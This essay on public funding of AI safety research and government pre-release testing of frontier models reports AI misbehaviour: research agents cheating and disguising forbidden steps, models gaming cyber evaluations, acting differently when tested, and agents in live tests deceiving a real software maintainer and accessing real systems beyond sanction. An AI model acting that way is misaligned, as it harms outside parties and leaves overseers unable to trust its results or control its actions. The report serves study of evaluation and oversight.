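*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, estimates how funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) affects patenting by companies. Committees organized by scientific field score NIH proposals, but institutes organized by disease fund them. Whether a proposal wins therefore depends partly on which others happen to compete for the same money, and some research areas receive more than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The paper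 uses these differences to estimate the effect of funding, and finds that an extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.7 patents held by companies.

That result supports the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that NIH money increased private innovation. If public funding had mainly displaced companies' own research, the net increase would have been close to zero. The number doesn't apply to AI safety, however, because drug research leads to patents, whereas an AI company may ignore a safety method that slows its model down, even if the method is free.

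In an earlier study, *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding medical researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, supports people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants of the period usually paid for a defined project. The charity's researchers produced 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent than similar scientists with NIH funding, and more papers that did badly.

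The comparison is less reliable than Howell's because the charity picks people it expects to excel, and matching them with other prize-winning scientists may not remove that advantage. Still, the pattern is consistent with researchers taking larger risks when a failed experiment won't end their funding. This is a reason to give long, flexible grants for basic alignment research and to avoid tying every payment to a milestone. But five years is a long time in AI, so the freedom to change direction may matter more than the length of the grant.

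### When AI systems do the research

These studies are about research done by people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of that work. They asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the result without showing the agent the test questions.

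For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which overstates how well they did.

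The difference in cost is still large. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the cost of chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

If a specialist needs two hours, at the same $150 an hour, to check whether one of the agents' methods works, checking all 150 methods would cost $45,000. Checking only the best five would cost $1,500, more than the model use that produced all 150. If safety research becomes this cheap, a government might get more for its money by funding computing and independent checks than by paying more people to propose and run experiments.

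Public funding could also pay for better tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests, so they needed several different measures of the same fault. Starting from a human idea made no difference to their performance. People may therefore contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting how to improve the score.

The monitoring system confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden step. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final checking, so it may have missed tricks that another model or a person would notice. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model. An outside group could repeat the experiment with the published code,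 and a small public grant would cover the cost.

Public money could not easily pay for the paper's most relevant experiment, because only people with access to an unfinished frontier model can run this kind of test. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Grants for such work would have to come with agreements on access.

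Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust a system they should not. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. A government can't solve this problem just by hiring more reviewers, because nobody yet knows how to review such work reliably. How to do so is a good subject for open grants.

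Formal verification avoids part of the difficulty, since a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter how an AI system found it. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want, and Ammann expects that to become the task that most needs human attention. Resolution is also investing heavily in automated research and hopes that better theory will help it choose which results to pursue.

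If AI systems could do research cheaply, prizes would also become more practical. A university group could enter for the price of a few days' computing, so having to raise money in advance would be less of an obstacle. But if thousands of automated entries competed, one could easily win by luck or by exploiting flaws in the test. The funder would have to limit the number of entries and keep a second, hidden test for the finalists.

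## Why governments might test AI themselves

Research can make future AI systems safer, but governments can't learn from it what the systems already in use can do. In August 2021, more than two years before Britain founded its institute, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments continuously measure and monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge University research centre and Jack Clark at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would cover.

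Advocates of government testing thought AI kept taking officials by surprise. Companies had spread face recognition and tools for faking video before governments had worked out how to respond. Officials had regular statistics on inflation and road traffic, but to learn about AI they usually convened experts, which was slow and happened only occasionally. Similar statistics on AI seemed feasible because researchers made most of their papers and test scores public.

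Whittlestone and Clark use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM improved its system in response. NIST found similar problems in 2019 when it tested more than a hundred systems. Both were occasional studies, and a company can change its product soon after one, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted a constant stream of results.

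They also wanted governments to follow AI research itself, by counting papers, comparing benchmark scores and estimating how much computing each project used. If cyberattack tools were improving faster than cyberdefence tools, for example, a government could put more money into cyberdefence.

Under their plan, the government would choose the questions and keep the main datasets and search tools, while universities and companies would do some of the specialised work. Doing the core work in-house would train officials who could also advise other departments. They worried most that a measurement office's results would have no effect on policy, so they recommended starting with small pilots that each answered a question some department was already asking.

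Governments could use test results to check whether AI products obey the law, or to rank them as the Energy Star label does for electrical appliances. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without government testing, harmful products would take politicians by surprise and lead them to pass rushed laws, and companies would pay for measurements that served their own interests.

The proposal was for officials to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, with no privileged access to company information. Governments now go further and test unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, which needs additional justification.

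### What only a government can collect

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which the British government helped fund, Elliot Jones and his colleagues look for gaps in private monitoring. For example, the research group Epoch tracks the size and cost of AI models, but it relies on what developers publish and misses unannounced models. The AI Incident Database depends on news stories and user reports, so it probably records spectacular failures more reliably than small, common ones.

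Developers were also publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing use, citing competition and safety. A government could require every developer to report these facts in a standard format. It could also receive trade secrets in confidence and require cloud companies to report how much computing power their customers use.

The institute cites a survey of people who audit algorithms. Their largest obstacles were companies that refused audits and the lack of any power to enforce them. Non-disclosure agreements also often prevented auditors from publishing their findings. A regulator with legal powers could overcome all these obstacles. But no regulator could audit more than a fraction of AI systems, and British regulators have little power abroad, where companies build many of the most advanced models.

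### What developers leave out

The first argument for government testing is that developers know more about their models than anyone else and have reason to report selectively. A company can mislead without lying by publishing three tests in which its model did well and leaving out a fourth in which it did badly.

Legal duties to report incidents don't fully ensure that officials learn about them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason, so the cases are stronger evidence that information fails to reach officials than that it was concealed.

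Private evaluators already test models, often with more experience than officials have, but a developer can refuse them access or control what they publish. Government testers face the same problem when they depend on voluntary cooperation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it in September 2026, though it gave American bodies access. The argument about selective reporting therefore supports an inspectorate with a legal right to see a company's records and repeat some of its tests, and applies only partly to a public body that tests by invitation.

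### Tests that need secret knowledge

To judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon, testers have to know which instructions would work. Governments have some of that knowledge, and they can't safely publish it in an answer key or give it to an ordinary testing company. An intelligence agency may also know of cyberattack methods that private testers have never seen. Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

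The argument supports testing by a security agency, which is broadly what the United States has chosen for cyber risks. Executive Order 14409 directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to lead the design of a classified benchmark. A commentary in the online journal Just Security argues that cyber capability is testable and much less open to dispute than whether a model could help build a biological weapon. If so, thresholds will be hardest to agree on for biological weapons, where the case for secrecy is at least as strong as it is for cyber risks.

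A developer can't easily challenge a test result if it doesn't know how officials reached it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (May 2026), law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a classified benchmark, combined with a say in which "trusted partners" get early access, lets officials pick winners and losers. They still thought the security benefits were worth the risk. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing its rules for using the results, even if it keeps the test questions secret.

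The American government has kept the rules secret too. It finished its framework for reviewing models by the beginning of August 2026, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it had still not published the document by 13 October. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework. In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as revealing very little.

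### Time to prepare

If a model that can break into hospital networks is due for release in April, a government that hears about it in January has three months to help hospitals fix their systems. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that Britain had a "foresight gap" because it could not see such advances coming. They proposed that leading developers voluntarily send the government reports on each major new model, covering the computing used and the results of all tests. Ideally, the first report would arrive at least a month before training began, and another at least a month before release.

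The scheme would be cheap, requiring one policy manager and two technical experts. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that early access to a finished model could not replace the reports, because the government lacked the skill to run some of the companies' tests and would learn of the model too late. They worried that reports might leak to rivals or criminals, and that companies might avoid tests whose results they would have to share. To keep companies testing, the government could promise limits on how it would use the information.

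Some governments have accepted the need to prepare. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Security Institute, a step that LawAI describes as strengthening the state's ability to understand frontier models. In the United States, Anthropic's Mythos model changed the Trump administration's view of AI risk, according to a discussion on Lawfare. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to avoid this kind of surprise.

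Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that governments should try to act first. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it should respond to the public's impulses. He also told 80,000 Hours that he fears locking society into a bad arrangement. These are good reasons to hesitate before making rules, but weaker reasons to refuse information. An official can read a developer's report, warn hospitals and still leave new laws until voters ask for them.

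Another objection is that officials would not understand what they read. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that even developers are still learning what their systems can do. She uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. She thinks officials would need commercial judgement about the industries that use AI as well as technical knowledge, and people with the right skills are already scarce.

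An in-house team would gain some of this skill by doing the work, and reading reports takes fewer specialists than running tests. But Howell's point about uncertainty still applies, because a report can cover only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. A small unit close to the departments that would have to respond may be enough for preparation, and it wouldn't need to pass or fail any model.

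### A measurement everyone can use

Safety measurement, like safety research, is a public good. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are considering the same AI system and each would spend $50,000 testing it. Together they would spend $50 million to learn much the same thing. A public body could run a thorough test for $2 million and give all of them the results.

Brookings gives the example of NIST, which has ranked face recognition systems since 2017. Developers submit their systems voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Buyers can use the rankings to compare brands. Brookings also argues that only a government agency has the authority to bring companies, academics and officials together to agree on what to measure.

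Companies and universities publish benchmarks, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found that these mostly measured accuracy, with few agreed tests for fairness or wider effects on society. A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. A government benchmark would have the same weakness if officials published every question, so they would have to keep some secret while publishing the method and scores.

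The US centre used to publish such results. In November 2024 it published its pre-release evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It compared the model with three others and reported that testers had got past the model's safeguards using publicly known methods. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the 2026 framework does not require the government or the companies to publish results, or even to say who took part.

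### Different reasons, different institutions

| Reason for testing | Suitable body | What it needs | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report selectively | Inspectorate | Legal access to company records | Regulators, and the public where possible |
| Some tests need secret knowledge | Security agency | Unreleased models and classified information | Cleared officials and the developer |
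| The state must prepare | Small unit near ministers | Early reports from developers | Departments that must respond |
| Everyone needs a shared measurement | Standards institute | The version that customers use | Everyone |

One organisation could try to do all of this, but the jobs conflict. A security agency that finds a weakness in a model may want to keep it quiet until defenders have fixed the systems at risk, while a hospital about to buy the model would want to know at once. A developer may also speak more freely to a unit that only gives advice than to an inspectorate that can punish it.

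Secrecy can also prevent governments from sharing measurements with each other. ITPro, citing Politico's sources, reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. That makes sense for an agency protecting American security, but it gives British officials less time to prepare. A government could instead have a security agency run the secret tests and a standards institute publish the rest.

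### False confidence

Passing a test may persuade people that a model is safe when the test has only failed to find a problem. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 8 of them, which the developers then fix. If people use the models as before, harm falls by four-fifths. But if they take a pass as proof of safety and connect the models to five times as many sensitive systems, the two remaining faults do as much harm as the original ten. A test that caught half the faults would bring no benefit if people connected the models to twice as many sensitive systems.

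Current tests are not good enough to justify that kind of trust. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) states, "We have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system." The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also describes frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing.

Public evaluators can reply that people would otherwise rely on the company's own assurances, which may be worse. They can also publish what they tried, how much effort they made and what they left out, rather than give a model a general pass. A buyer would then know, for example, that two weeks of attempts to misuse a model for fraud had failed, but that nobody had tested it in a hospital.

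This remedy requires publication, so a secret review is more likely to create false confidence. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and that the process had been "productive", CBS News reported. The public knew that officials had examined Astra but had no official findings to help them judge the value of the review.

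### Useful products delayed

Each week of testing before release can be expensive. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $1 billion a month during that period, a month's delay could cost its developer $1 billion, although some of that money would go to rivals. Even if all of it were lost, the month of testing would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $200 billion harm by at least half a percentage point.

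A shortage of testers could make delays worse. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took the 90 days in the draft order of May 2026, or about two if each took the 30 days in the final order.

Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, doubts that every model release needs a review (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). He thinks models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so each release may add little risk. He fears that reviews could create "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate" and delay tools that defenders need.

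A small improvement can make a model much more dangerous. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be fairly harmless without an expert to help, while its successor can finish the attack alone. Officials could test that successor thoroughly and check minor updates quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a lack of review may slow the use of AI, because large companies hesitate to adopt models whose dangers they can't judge.

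### From voluntary testing to licensing

Sceptics also feared that voluntary testing would become compulsory in practice. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of the first version of the order about three hours before the ceremony. His former AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, reportedly to tell him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would become licensing. Both the draft and the order Trump signed in June expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Stout was still uneasy, calling a review based on classified benchmarks "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later".

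By 26 June Ball thought it had already happened. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had apparently gotten OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. He complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

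The sceptics' prediction has held up well, but testing alone did not cause the restrictions. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* attributes the order's approach to a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. An administration that governs this way could pressure a developer without running any tests. Before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

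A law could set published criteria and a right of appeal, though it might also openly make testing compulsory. Some people want compulsory testing, and Just Security's earlier commentary calls the review's voluntary nature the order's main flaw. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a licensing law would face difficulties in American courts, including free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models.

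The risk of unofficial licensing also depends on what kind of body does the testing. A standards institute that publishes scores for products already on sale has little power to hold up a release. A security agency that tests unreleased models against a secret threshold has much more, so there is a greater need for legal limits on what its officials may do with the results.

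## How a test before release is carried out

In April 2026 UK AISI let Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, attack a simulated company computer network. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the model finished all of them in 3 of its 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model had completed the attack before. How much the result means depends on choices the testers made, many of them before they had the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute was making such choices in October 2024, nearly a year after it was founded.

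### Access to the model

Testers ask the developer for both the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which tries to carry out any request, including harmful ones. If the helpful-only version gives useful answers to 80 out of 100 dangerous questions and the public version to only 4, the safeguards are blocking 95 per cent of the useful answers. Testers who saw only the public version would underestimate how dangerous the model would be if criminals found a way past the safeguards.

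UK AISI also wants to switch safety filters on and off itself and to fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on chosen tasks. Its staff talk regularly with the company's testers before and during the work, and use the company's internal results to check their own. All of this depends on voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October 2026 a British minister still had to reassure the public that the institute could test the latest models.

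To protect developers' secrets, UK AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and only staff on a named list can see the material. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log its test questions, because they could train their next model on them. The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST, specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

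### Choosing what to test

Testers can't try everything, so they start with a route by which the model might cause harm. Criminals who want to shut down a water company, for example, have to get into its network, find the computers that run the pumps and then disable them. If many criminals can already get into the network but few can find the right computers, a model that helps find them adds more danger than one that helps with the break-in. UK AISI calls this kind of analysis risk modelling. It wants to decide in advance which scores would cross a dangerous threshold, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. In 2024 it had only begun to identify such thresholds.

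The test questions should also resemble those that the person in the risk model would ask. If that person is a novice, testers can use questions that real novices asked in recorded sessions, because an expert's precise question might get an answer that a novice wouldn't know how to ask for. When a task is too dangerous to test directly, testers need a harmless substitute that requires the same skills, and specialists have to confirm that it does.

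Testers also choose which models to test. Before a model is finished, they can estimate how capable it will be from the computing power used to train it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on the frontier models that people are most likely to use in high-stakes settings. The institute admits that this focus could miss other systems that pose a risk. A small model built for a single dangerous purpose would be one example.

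In 2024 UK AISI was trying out three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next.

| Tier | What testers do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | For a first look | 1–2 weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards and some expert red-teaming | When the first tests suggest a relevant gain in ability | 1–2 weeks |
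| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study | After a large jump in ability or a worrying second result | Several weeks |

Together, the first two tiers can take up to four weeks. If American reviewers worked at the same pace, the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 could run out before they had properly started the third tier. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

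### Questions the model has never seen

Testers need new questions because a model's training data may include the old ones. In October 2026 the US centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published results from a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions concern work that could serve good or bad purposes, such as making a protein.

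Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 models. A typical model answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error for one model is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap of about 17 points.

The results on safeguards are more worrying, because models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could be used for harm. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

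Scale also describes DualChem as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but the benchmark can't measure that by itself. It counts a model's correct answers and doesn't compare people who use the model with people who don't.

Scale kept the questions private because models do better on tests that circulate widely. If a model that could answer half of a 600-question test unaided saw 60 of the questions, with the answers, during training, it would get those 60 right along with half of the other 540, and score 55 per cent. It would then appear better than an equally capable model that had never seen the questions.

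UK AISI also writes much of its report in advance. Before the model arrives, staff record the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons they will make and the kinds of claim the results could support. They leave the exact prompts open because they can refine them only once they have the model. Writing the plan early lets reviewers check the design without the pressure of a release date, and makes it harder to pick out the most striking results later.

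### How hard to push the model

A model usually does better if testers work on elicitation. They can try different instructions, give it software tools, let it check its own work or fine-tune it for the task. But if they keep adjusting the instructions until the model solves a particular set of tasks, its score on that set will be too high, so UK AISI uses one set for elicitation and another for the final test.

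The result also depends on how much computing the model can use. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Its three successes in ten therefore show only what it could do within that limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens might succeed more often.

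The largest possible token budget isn't right for every test. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running comparison of models. This understates what the newest models can do, but it keeps the results comparable over time. Finding the most a model can achieve requires a different test from tracking how quickly models are improving.

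### Scoring and human comparisons

Tasks are easiest to score when the result is a clear pass or fail. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. No model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

Written answers are harder to score. UK AISI has another AI model mark them against a list of points that experts drew up, and compares its marks with those of human experts. Mistakes in marking can partly cancel out in the average score. Suppose 300 of 600 answers are correct, and the marking model rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones and accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones. It would pass 315 answers, close to the true number, but would mark 45 of the 600 wrongly. If one developer's model wrote more persuasive wrong answers than another's,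 the comparison would be unfair.

Testers can also score partial success. In the network attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Recording the steps completed lets officials see that a model is getting closer to a full attack before it can complete one.

UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. It also estimates how long a human would need for its shorter tasks, and uses these times to measure the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months for the leading models since late 2024. The previous November it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the new rate the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold,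 which leaves defenders much less time to prepare.

These estimates have weak points, most of which UK AISI acknowledges. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure those models properly. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months whichever model is left out, which is reassuring, but this check wouldn't reveal a poor choice of tasks because every model took the same ones.

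The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. An expert with internet access and a reason to try hard will finish sooner than a bored volunteer with neither, so the same model will look less impressive next to the expert.

### What ten attempts can show

In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate had doubled. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

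These runs alone therefore do not show an improvement. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take 8.4 billion tokens. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are clear. This saves computing, but distinguishing versions with similar rates still takes many attempts.

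The newer version also did better on a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the earlier Mythos Preview, but that is too few attempts to show that the two were equally capable.

For some decisions the exact success rate hardly matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. With a 30 per cent chance each time, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time. Even at 7 per cent, the bottom of the range, at least one would succeed about half the time. This reasoning applies best to victims that aren't watching, since a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the rest.

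Rare failures are harder to rule out. A model that does something dangerous once in every 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, so testers who see no failures in 300 runs still can't rule out a failure rate near 1 per cent. If people used the model a million times a day, that rate would mean about 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

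Red-teaming can uncover a rare failure sooner, but it can't show how often that failure would happen in ordinary use, because ordinary users behave differently from people trying to break the model.

### Trials with volunteers

An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (about 6.6 per cent).

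The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, though chance could explain that gap too. The volunteers used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

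A larger trial would help, but it would be slow and expensive. If 6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 per cent. Nobody could recruit, supervise and assess 700 people in a laboratory during a 30-day review. UK AISI therefore uses occasional human trials to learn what level of model ability should cause concern, then watches for that level with cheaper automated tests. This works only if automated test scores are a good guide to how much a model helps people.

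### What the developer may change

UK AISI wants enough time to check its findings and give them to the developer before release. A useful report might describe a method that got past the safeguards, or a kind of harmful request that the model readily answered. The developer can then retrain the model, strengthen its filters, limit who may use it, postpone the release, or release the model unchanged. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use the findings to strengthen safeguards and make deployment decisions, and NIST describes its own agreements as leading to "voluntary product improvements".

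Testers have to decide how much to tell the developer. If they report only that the safeguards failed, the developer may not know what to fix. If they hand over every question and every successful attack, the developer can fix just those cases and leave the underlying weakness in place. Testers who have found ten similar successful attacks could give the developer five, wait for the repair and then try the other five. If those still worked, the repair was too narrow.

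Any change to the model, whether a repair or an improvement in ability, also makes the test out of date. UK AISI points out that the newer Mythos Preview showed a notable jump in ability without being a new release, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Ideally, testers would examine the exact version the public will get, but the developer may still be changing it in the last few days before release, when there is time only for quick automated tests.

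### Limits that more attempts would not remove

Running the 32-step attack more times would not show how Mythos Preview would fare against a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders and few of the security tools a real company might have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. It plans to build better-defended simulated networks.

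Even Cooling Tower, a test that imitates an industrial system, was hard to interpret at first. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was almost no evidence of how well it could attack that equipment.

A model can also get the right answer by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may still be dangerous, but its score no longer measures the skill the testers meant to test. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes. A single attempt can run to millions of tokens, so they need software to pick out the parts worth reading. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

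Testing just before release can also come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge while developers are still building a system. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, weeks or months before anyone outside the company might have used them. A government that examines only finished models would learn about such a danger after it had caused harm. UK AISI wants to work with developers on technical practices that could later become formal standards, and isn't trying to impose requirements.

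Countries could save time by sharing the work, provided they trust each other's methods. A network of ten public institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If two institutes follow the same rules on token budgets and scoring, one can repeat the other's test to check the result. Without such rules, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or from how they tested it.

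### Tests that reached real people

Testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven frontier models between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In 10 of those runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

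UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what criminals might do with the models. The agents therefore didn't break out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. UK AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The institute is still unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

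The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the runs had begun on 25 July, so some actions may have gone unnoticed for much longer. It was fortunate that the testers ran the evaluation so many times. If the behaviour occurs in 10 out of 122 runs, there is a more than 40 per cent chance that ten runs will contain no example. This assumes that each run is independent, but some agents found and used material left by agents in earlier runs.

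Private testing has had similar accidents. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a private testing firm, had misconfigured the test environments it provided. One model identified the systems as real and continued anyway. Another recognised that it was on the live internet but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought it had already gone too far. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in tests that Irregular ran on its models.

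Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so a developer could run hundreds of tests without seeing the problem. But the number of incidents matters less than what might have happened in each, and a government evaluator may be testing the models most able to do damage, with their safeguards turned off.

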